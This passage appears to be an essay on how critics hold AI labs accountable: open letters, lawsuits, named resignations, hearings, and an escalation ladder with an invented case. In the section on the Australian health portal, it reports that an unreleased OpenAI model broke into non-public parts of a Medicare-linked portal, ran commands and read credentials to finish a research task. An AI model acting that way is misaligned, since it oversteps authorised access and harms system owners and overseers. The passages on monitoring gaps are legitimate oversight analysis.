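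The signatories also argued that the officials' own power was at stake. While the nonprofit ran the company, its directors owed a legal duty to the public, which the attorneys general could enforce. If control passed to an ordinary board, only shareholders could complain, and most of them would want more profit.

Some of the signatories' best evidence came from another venue, Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress. He had said that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and had gone through the safeguards one by one. The signatories compared his list with the new plan and asked why arrangements that had protected the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it a year later. OpenAI had not said whether it would keep the cap on investors' profits, so they also relied on press reports that recent investors had made removing it a condition of their investment.

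#### What OpenAI changed

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the offices of both attorneys general. The timing suggests that the letter helped, but both offices had started examining the plan before the letter appeared. Musk's lawsuit against the company was also pending, and OpenAI had little reason to acknowledge it as an influence.

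Some of the signatories wrote again a week later (Not For Private Gain, 2025). They welcomed the change but pointed out that OpenAI hadn't explained what "control" meant. Under Delaware law, the directors of the new corporation would by default have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, whoever had appointed them. The group therefore asked the officials to make OpenAI write the mission's priority into the corporation's founding document. They also wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit's board or some other independent means of enforcement. In its own letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) defended itself, blaming the changes to its structure on competition from companies focused on private gain.

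The restructuring went ahead on 28 October 2025, after Bonta and Jennings obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the original plan.

| Issue | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors must put the mission before profit | No | On safety and security decisions only |
| The nonprofit can halt a model's release | No | Yes, through its safety committee |
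| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | No | Yes, and it can dismiss them |
| Attorneys general can oversee the company | Hardly at all | Partly, with at least quarterly meetings with senior executives |
| The nonprofit's share of the company | Reportedly 9 to 19 percent | 26 percent, worth about $130 billion |
| AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit | No | No |

The group called this a substantial improvement, although it still thought the restructuring contradicted OpenAI's charitable purpose. It also found weaknesses in the new arrangement. The two boards had the same members except for one person, so the nonprofit's directors would often be supervising themselves. Other shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months with a two-thirds vote.

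#### The verdict

Musk's case came to trial in spring 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and a reversal of the restructuring. After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late. The time limit for suing was three years for one of his claims and two for the other. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May.

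The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jury never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, because the verdict form dealt only with the deadlines. Musk said he would appeal. OpenAI's lawyers had told the jury that he once proposed a for-profit structure under his own control, and after the verdict they called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor.

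The trial did produce evidence that a letter could not have compelled. Much of the testimony concerned Altman's integrity and the manoeuvring that had annoyed his colleagues, many of whom had since left (CGTN (2026)). A court order reversing the restructuring would have gone much further than anything the attorneys general obtained, and the possibility of one may have made OpenAI more willing to settle with them. But the court changed nothing about how the company is run.

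The attorneys general obtained the concessions in private meetings. The letter probably helped by giving them a detailed list of what to ask for, made public so that voters could compare it with the result. The best evidence for this concerns the OpenAI Charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to building AGI and to help it instead. The signatories had named this promise as one of the six safeguards at risk, and a lawyer in Jennings's office later called OpenAI's agreement to keep the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the officials might have thought of it themselves, and the Charter still isn't in the corporation's founding document, where the promise would be legally binding.

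### What a signed account adds

Two resignations in autumn 2026 show how readers benefit when insiders use their own names. Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September in seven posts on X and an interview with The Wall Street Journal. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic on 3 October.

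Readers who know who a critic is can consider what he was in a position to see and what he stood to gain. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company could have cost him money. Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. Someone who oversaw those reports is better placed than most to judge whether the company takes enough care with them.

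A named critic can also compare employers. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed at length in Turkish, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply absorbed the risks to civilisation. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks well but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology first. If an anonymous source had said this, readers wouldn't have known whether the speaker had worked at both companies.

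Colleagues can also reply to a named critic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly answered that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). Amodei wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

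#### What the two accounts lacked

Interviewers could press Coxon on what he had seen. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he told Axios he had never personally seen the company sacrifice safety to stay ahead of other labs. He was worried about where the pressure to move fast would lead. His first post had said that neither company was acting responsibly, which many readers probably took as a report of specific misconduct. It was a judgement about the whole race to build more powerful AI, and several well-informed colleagues shared it, but it gave a regulator nothing to investigate.

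The newspaper extracts from Robinson's essay have a similar gap, because they include no launch at which a named person skipped a particular test. He described a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" and relies on fixing problems after release. He wanted labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against human error. OpenAI replied, as quoted in The Indian Express, that it paused training or held back models when it needed to slow down. An outsider can't check Robinson's description or OpenAI's reply without knowing what happened before each of the 12 launches.

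The two OpenAI employees whose emails reached The New York Times in September were not named, so readers couldn't judge their seniority or motives. But the emails had recipients and made a specific request, and the company could have denied that they existed. Mills's November article also drew on many sources, whereas a resignation essay gives one person's opinion.

A named author is also easy to sue and may have signed a confidentiality agreement, so she has reason to leave out the details that would prove her point. The two kinds of account therefore work best together. A reporter with documents can establish what happened, and a former employee who signs her name can explain why people inside the company let it happen and answer questions about it.

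### What questions bring out

People who write a statement choose what to leave out. A witness can also leave things out, but someone can ask her about them, and if she avoids the question, the transcript will show it.

Former staff have used testimony to make public claims that they might not have risked in a post. In September 2024, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods, weaknesses in the company's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. The claim was specific, and he made it under his own name, at some risk of prosecution if he was lying. But the witnesses were all critics or former insiders, so nobody from OpenAI had to answer him at the hearing. Two years later, Reuters' sources were still describing security problems at the company.

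#### New York, October 2026

The New York City Council questioned both critics and companies on 5 October. Coxon testified with Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Officials from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified under oath. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026), all of these companies except Meta agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas. SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, received a subpoena but sent nobody.

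CBS News' *New York City Council AI hearing on Monday to feature testimony* reports that OpenAI sent the council a letter before the hearing, saying that it tested its models for dangerous capabilities and sometimes paused training to strengthen safeguards. At the hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked each company to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said "I don't know" and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of those was remotely acceptable. She added that companies should not train models unless they could make "an extremely strong case" that people could keep them under control.

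KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reports that Menin called Dwyer's answer "flippant at best", but it is more useful to critics than the letter was. Dwyer set a standard, under oath, for training a model at all, not just for releasing one. Critics can now ask OpenAI to publish the case it made before each new training run, just as the signatories of the 2025 letter used what Altman had told Congress.

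Jumaane Williams, New York City's Public Advocate (an elected watchdog), also asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most. The published account includes the question but no reply (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The companies avoided a direct answer when asked who would be liable if a model caused deaths or serious financial harm.

Testimony also leaves an unusually complete record. The hearing lasted more than ten hours, with 106 speakers, and anyone can search the full transcript and the 45 documents before the council in BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Very few people will read a transcript that long, so most of the public knows only the exchanges reporters chose. A city council also has limited power over companies that operate worldwide, although members were considering ten bills, including one that would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from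 their information.

#### The Australian health portal

OpenAI's appearance before Australian parliamentarians the next day is a closer test of what questioning adds, because the company had already apologised. In June 2026 one of its unreleased models was researching public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it got into non-public parts of a portal connected to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model ran commands there, read internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

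In August, while reviewing its training runs after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI learned that its models had breached Australian government websites. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly available address. Later that month the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. OpenAI then apologised publicly (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026) and promised to send Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney.

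In his opening statement, which OpenAI released in advance, Kwon apologized again. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the models had used Australian government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that the company should have handled its response better. Someone who read only the statement would not have learned what had gone wrong with the response.

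At the hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. In other words, the company had waited because it did not yet have all the information. He said it was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support a legal duty to report such breaches. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

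That last admission matters most to lawmakers and is the least likely to appear in a prepared apology. It means Australia's knowledge of the breach depended on the goodwill of the company responsible, which is a strong argument for the reporting duty Kwon had just endorsed. Australian law also makes such candour easier, because litigants generally can't use what a witness tells a parliamentary committee against him in court.

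The committee also got a commitment from a competitor, Anthropic, which told the same hearing that it had reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems. Outsiders can't check that review, but if someone later finds such contact, Anthropic will have to explain what it told parliament.

The questioning was limited because Altman declined to appear and Kwon could speak only about the company's part in the delay. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that emails and text messages later revealed delays in Canberra too. Legislators are good at questioning a foreign company, but reporters may be more willing to ask what their own government did with the warning.

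### Matching the claim to the venue

Technical criticism should be published where other people can repeat the work. If a researcher thinks a lab's test of a model's hacking ability is too easy, she should post her method and results on a forum or publish a paper, leaving out anything that would mainly help attackers. Other researchers and the lab's own engineers can then look for mistakes. After they have checked her work, she can send a reporter the post and the replies. Before then, a legislator or a judge couldn't settle the argument and would probably have to take one side's word for it.

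The best evidence for a claim about a contract is the contract itself. A reporter can confirm that the document is genuine, find other people who signed it, and keep the source's identity secret. The company can then correct the wording within days. An employee who posts her own copy shows readers only her terms, and the company will know who broke its confidentiality. If she mainly wants to change or escape her own agreement, she needs a lawyer more than publicity.

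A claim that a lab has broken the law should go to an official who can enforce that law. The critic should say which provision the lab broke, what evidence she has and what she wants the official to do, as the people who wrote to Bonta and Jennings did. She can publish her letter if she thinks the official needs encouragement to act. She should sue only if the law gives her a claim of her own, she can afford to lose, and she has checked the filing deadline. If she knows important facts about someone else's case, she should offer to testify.

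Political claims are about what risks the public should accept, and no document can prove them. An open letter suits a short demand that many people already support, because its influence depends on the number and standing of those who sign. An essay suits one person's argument about something harder to define, such as Robinson's view of OpenAI's culture. Testimony is better when legislators are undecided, since they can ask about the argument's weak points and how much the witness saw for herself.

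Many critics have several claims, and they usually shouldn't make them all in the same place. Suppose a former employee believes that her lab skipped a safety test it had promised, and also that it should stop building more powerful models. She should take the skipped test to the attorney general or a reporter, with dates and documents, and argue for stopping in an essay or at a hearing. Then an official who disagrees with her about the future of AI can still investigate the skipped test.

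## How should a concern be escalated?

Someone who has found a problem at a lab has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait for an answer, and what to do if none comes. An escalation ladder is an ordered set of steps from private feedback to public criticism, with a stated trigger for each step. It lets a critic make most of these decisions calmly, before the argument starts.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

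Current and former lab staff proposed a simple ladder in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), their open letter against broad confidentiality agreements. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not use non-disparagement clauses to stop criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
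- Staff should be free to raise concerns openly, including in public, if they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The last principle goes furthest because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it first, but held that until then staff should be free to go to the public.

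Much therefore depends on who decides whether a process is adequate. The signatories meant a process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent organisation. OpenAI's reporting line seems to fall short, because its compliance team decides which safety concerns directors hear about and no independent organisation receives them. OpenAI could answer that its staff may go to regulators at any time. An employee who relied on the letter to go to the press could still lose her job, because the letter's principles have no legal force and American law seldom protects such leaks.

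The company's reply, as quoted in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, praised "rigorous debate" but did not address the four principles. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. The complaint was a little unfair, since they were asking for permission to give details, but a lab can dismiss a general warning much more easily than a specific one. Neel Nanda, the only current lab employee to sign by name, later doubted that more public statements would help. He still works at Google DeepMind.

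### Before the first email

AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* advises staff to see a lawyer before raising a concern, even internally, because their protection depends on what they have signed and what they have already said. They may also want to check whether they are right, and AIWI runs a free service for this called Third Opinion. Employees submit an anonymous question that leaves out sensitive information, and AIWI finds independent experts and passes on their answers. Some concerns should go no further than this, and according to *Launching Third Opinion*, employees have no duty to act on what they learn.

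An employee still has to decide whether to trust an adviser. In *Safety consultations for AI lab employees* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, offered to advise lab staff and put potential whistleblowers in touch with people who could help. A reader asked for strong evidence that he could keep a secret. He admitted he had none that a stranger could check, though someone else vouched for him. An employee who is unsure of an adviser should first ask a question that would do her little harm if it leaked.

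### The six steps

| Step | Take it when | Record | Stop or step back if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Written private concern with a specific request | The facts look sound after a check | Date, recipient, exact request, date for an answer | The lab makes the change or shows that the concern is mistaken |
| 2. Named decision-maker | The date passes, or the reply avoids the request | Who decided, what they knew, their reason | The reason is good and no law or published promise is at stake |
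| 3. Board or official | The decision-maker refuses, misses the date, or is part of the problem | What the critic sent, any reference number, any promised date | The board or official takes it up and sets an acceptable date |
| 4. Notice with a date | Nobody acts in time, and publication would probably help | Proof of delivery, deadline for corrections, every reply | The lab disproves the claim, or publication would endanger people |
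| 5. Public statement | The date arrives | The final text, the evidence, any change the lab has made | The claim turns out to be wrong, in which case the critic corrects it publicly |
| 6. Wider campaign | The lab still doesn't act, and others want the same change | The demand, and what the lab has promised | The lab meets the demand |

A good request is specific enough for the lab to answer yes or no. For example, "please run the monitoring system on every test in which a model can execute code, by 26 April" is better than "please take monitoring more seriously", which the lab can answer politely without committing to anything. The critic should make the request in writing so that she can show it to a director later.

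Employees have to be careful about which records they keep. OpenAI lists taking documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects doing so, and treats using unauthorised communication channels as a security breach. An employee can usually keep a plain list of dates, recipients and replies, and should ask a lawyer before copying anything else.

If the first reply doesn't resolve her concern, she needs to know who made the decision and what information they had. "The team considered it" doesn't provide either.

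Many concerns should stop at this point. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether colleagues made it in good faith, for sound reasons and after a proper debate, and says that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for a dispute over which of two tests is better. But well-meaning people can debate a decision thoroughly and still break the law or a published promise, and the people a mistake would harm may have had no say in it. A critic should escalate further if either is true and the harm could be serious.

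A board member or official can also bury a complaint. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders suggested sending an anonymous concern at the same time to every director, any relevant regulator, and an independent government body with technical expertise. His example of a bad system is a telephone line to a single director who can tell who is calling. Saunders, who signed the letter, also wanted the independent body to be able to say publicly that it had received several worrying reports, without revealing their contents.

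Evaluators can settle much of the escalation process in their access agreements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes escalation procedures among the terms that a lab and its evaluators should agree on before work begins. A concern might go first to a senior safety employee, then to a board committee, then to a government body. Lab staff may also tell evaluators about concerns they have not raised with their managers, so the agreement should cover how evaluators handle them.

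An insider should take the same care as any other critic when giving notice and making a public statement, but she should also reveal as little confidential information as she can. She can't count on staying anonymous. AIWI cites a February 2026 report that OpenAI had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents to work out which employees had seen information that appeared in the press.

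A campaign needs allies, and most critics would do better to give their evidence to an existing group than to start their own. The campaigners should agree in advance on what would end the campaign, as animal-welfare groups do.

An outsider who relies only on public documents can usually start at step 4.

### How long to wait

A critic who waits gives the lab a chance to fix the problem quietly, but the problem continues in the meantime. She can calculate whether a particular wait is justified. Let *H* be the harm the problem does each week, and *C* the harm from going public, which might include the loss of her job or her access to the lab, and any help the story gives to attackers. Let *q* be the chance that the lab fixes the problem privately within *w* weeks.

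Assume for now that publicity would produce the fix immediately. If the critic publishes today, the total cost is *C*. If she waits *w* weeks and publishes only if the lab has done nothing, the expected cost is:

*w* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *C*

Waiting is better when this is less than *C*, which simplifies to:

*w* × *H* < *q* × *C*

If *H* is 1 and *C* is 10, publicity does as much harm as ten weeks of the problem. If the lab has a 40 percent chance of fixing the problem privately, *q* × *C* is 4 and the limit on waiting is four weeks. The calculation includes all four weeks of harm even if the lab acts on the second day, so it slightly understates the case for waiting.

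The critic should wait at most four weeks, and she gains nothing by waiting past the second week if the lab will have decided by then. At the end of each week she can check whether the chance of a fix in the coming week is still above *H* divided by *C*, which is 10 percent in this example. It probably isn't if the lab has sent three friendly replies and taken no action.

#### If publicity might not work

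Publicity often fails to produce a fix, especially when the fix would delay a model. Suppose publicity has a 50 percent chance of working, and the problem will continue for another 40 weeks if it fails. The expected harm from publishing now is then 30, with 10 from the publicity and 20 from the chance that the problem continues. A private fix would avoid all of that harm, so the limit rises to 0.4 × 30, or 12 weeks.

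Doubts about publicity are therefore a reason to be more patient with the private route, and sometimes a reason not to publish at all. In this example, publication causes 10 units of harm and prevents 20 on average, so it is still worth doing if the lab refuses. If it had only a 20 percent chance of working, it would prevent 8 on average, and she would do better to take the matter to an official.

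#### What changes the numbers

Software companies' response to deadlines suggests that a credible deadline makes a lab more likely to fix a problem privately. If the deadline raises *q*, the chance of a private fix, from 40 to 60 percent, the longest wait worth accepting goes from four weeks to six. A four-week wait, which only broke even before, now saves two units.

The critic's legal position can matter even more. Under the EU's whistleblower directive, the three months for following up a report begin only after an initial seven days, according to the European Parliament, so an employee may have to wait about 14 weeks. With *H* at 1 and *C* at 10, that would be too long even if a fix were certain. But an employee who publishes early may lose the directive's protection, so her *C* is higher. If it is 40, the limit is 16 weeks, and she may reasonably wait much longer than an outsider who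 has noticed the same problem.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, and *C* is easy to exaggerate because it falls mostly on the critic, while *H* falls mostly on strangers. *C* can still be very large. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but AIWI says he remains unemployed. *H* can also be hard to judge because harm may begin before launch. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK.

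Real cases are only a rough check on the calculation. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking Google for clarification about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, before he resigned and spoke publicly. Google eventually dropped the project. His is one of six cases with named whistleblowers in AIWI's collection. In all six, the whistleblower tried internal channels first and the company changed something. But AIWI chose its cases from more than 70, so we can't tell from the collection how often this approach works.

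### How escalation goes wrong

The most common failure is probably that the private exchange never ends, with each polite reply leading only to another reminder. In Saunders's example, a company promises an answer within 30 days. Eve, an imaginary employee, hears nothing in that time and then talks to a reporter, sharing as little confidential information as possible. If a lab sets no deadline, the critic should set one and extend it only if the lab makes a definite commitment.

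Some critics announce a publication date and then let it pass. The lab learns that it can ignore their next message, and may ignore other critics' deadlines too. Critics should have the article drafted, a publisher ready and any legal questions answered before they announce a date. They shouldn't say they will publish if they can't do so lawfully.

The full ladder is too slow for urgent danger. If the harm is 20 a week instead of 1, the limit in the first example falls from four weeks to less than a day and a half. OpenAI's models reached the public internet 11 days after staff looked into a security alert and let testing continue. An employee who gave each manager two weeks to respond would still have been waiting for the first. In an emergency, she should call the people who can stop the work and, if they don't stop it, contact an official the same day. Publishing early makes sense mainly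 when the public could use the information to protect itself. Impatience doesn't justify skipping steps, and Saunders's example of bad conduct is an employee who ignores a working channel and posts an angry thread containing trade secrets.

#### Notice, threats and silence

A notice tells the lab what the critic is going to do. A threat tells the lab what she will do unless it gives her something:

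- **Notice:** "I will publish on 24 May. If you fix this first, the article will say so."
- **Threat:** "I will publish on 24 May unless you fix this."

If a researcher threatens to go public unless a lab fixes a problem, the lab can bargain for her silence. It can offer a partial fix, then access to its next model, then perhaps a job, and each offer gives her a reason to wait longer. Meanwhile, the people at risk don't know about the problem and have no part in the negotiation. Demanding money in return for silence is a crime in many places. Asking for a safety fix is very different, but the lab's lawyers may still describe it as blackmail if she makes her silence conditional on the fix.

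Before a critic tells the lab she will publish, she can drop the matter if the lab fixes the problem privately. Once she has told the lab, she should publish on the date she gave whether or not the problem has been fixed, and report any fix. The lab still has a reason to hurry, because an article about a problem it has fixed will embarrass it much less. At this stage, *C* in the calculation is how much more an article would hurt the lab if the problem remained than if it had been fixed.

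Labs can also buy a departing employee's silence before that person has a specific criticism to make. Daniel Kokotajlo risked equity worth $1.7 million to $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, according to press estimates cited by AIWI. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would say. More than 500 people may have signed the agreement.

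Evaluators face a similar problem if their contracts let a lab withdraw before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions this option as a way to protect the lab's reputation, but a lab could use it to suppress an unfavorable report. Evaluators who accept such a clause should insist on the right to announce that the lab withdrew. The paper also suggests letting the lab check facts and publish its own response, which would let it answer criticism without being able to block the report.

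A critic's best protection is a fixed policy that she announces before any dispute. Under it, she might give two weeks' notice, publish on the date she names, report any repair, and accept nothing in return for delay. If a lab then offers her a deal, she can refuse without seeming hostile because accepting would break a public promise. The policy also makes her publication dates easier to believe. It should include any exceptions, for example when the details would help attackers and a repair is nearly ready, or when an investigator asks her to wait.

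An employee who escalates a concern only once in her life has no record of following an escalation policy. She can state her rule for escalating in her first email, before she knows how the lab will respond, or work with an organisation that already has a policy.

Campaigners do bargain by offering to stop protesting if a company meets their demand. But the demand and the protest are public, and the campaigners aren't offering to hide what they know.

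### An invented case

This case is invented. Mara works for a small non-profit that tests AI models. Its agreement with a lab called Northgate lets it publish its conclusions, although Northgate can redact trade secrets. The non-profit has a public policy of giving two weeks' notice, publishing on time and accepting nothing in return for delay.

Mara discovers that Northgate's monitoring system doesn't cover its hacking tests, in which models write and run code. (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports a similar gap at OpenAI, where the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.) Mara thinks publicity would do about as much harm as leaving the tests unmonitored for ten weeks, mainly because her group might lose access to the next model. She estimates a 40 percent chance that private feedback will lead to a fix and decides to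 wait no more than four weeks before reconsidering.

On 12 April she emails the head of testing:

> Your monitoring system does not cover the hacking tests, although the models in them can run code. Please turn it on for all of these tests by 26 April, or tell me by then who decided against it and why. I can show your engineers the gap this week.

On 16 April he thanks her and says his team is looking into it. She records the reply but doesn't count it as an answer. On 26 April nothing has changed, so she asks who makes the decision and writes to that person, the vice-president for infrastructure. On 3 May the vice-president refuses, because monitoring would slow the tests and Northgate plans to release a model in June. Mara writes to the chair of the board's safety committee the same day. On 10 May the chair replies that the committee will discuss it on 15 June.

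When her four weeks are up, she redoes the calculation. Northgate has already refused once, so she thinks there is a 10 percent chance it will act soon if she just keeps asking, which would justify waiting one more week. She thinks a firm date would raise the chance to 30 percent, which would justify waiting up to three weeks. She tells Northgate that she will publish on 24 May and needs any corrections by 19 May.

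On 13 May Northgate offers her group early access to its next model if she waits until after the June release. She replies with a link to the policy and keeps a copy of the offer. On 20 May Northgate turns on monitoring for the tests with internet access, about half of the total, and she checks that it works.

Mara publishes two pages on 24 May. They describe the gap, list the dates she told Northgate about it, and explain which tests Northgate now monitors and which it doesn't. She leaves out anything that would help someone exploit the gap. A reporter writes about it, and a large customer asks Northgate about the half of the tests it doesn't monitor. On 7 June Northgate extends monitoring to every hacking test. Mara confirms this, adds it to the page and takes the matter no further.

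If Mara had been a Northgate employee, she would have seen a lawyer before 12 April. After the refusal on 3 May, she would probably have gone to the state attorney general rather than the public, because the law protects that kind of report better. If the head of testing had replied on 16 April that a separate system already monitored the hacking tests, and had let her check it, she would have closed the matter without making it public.
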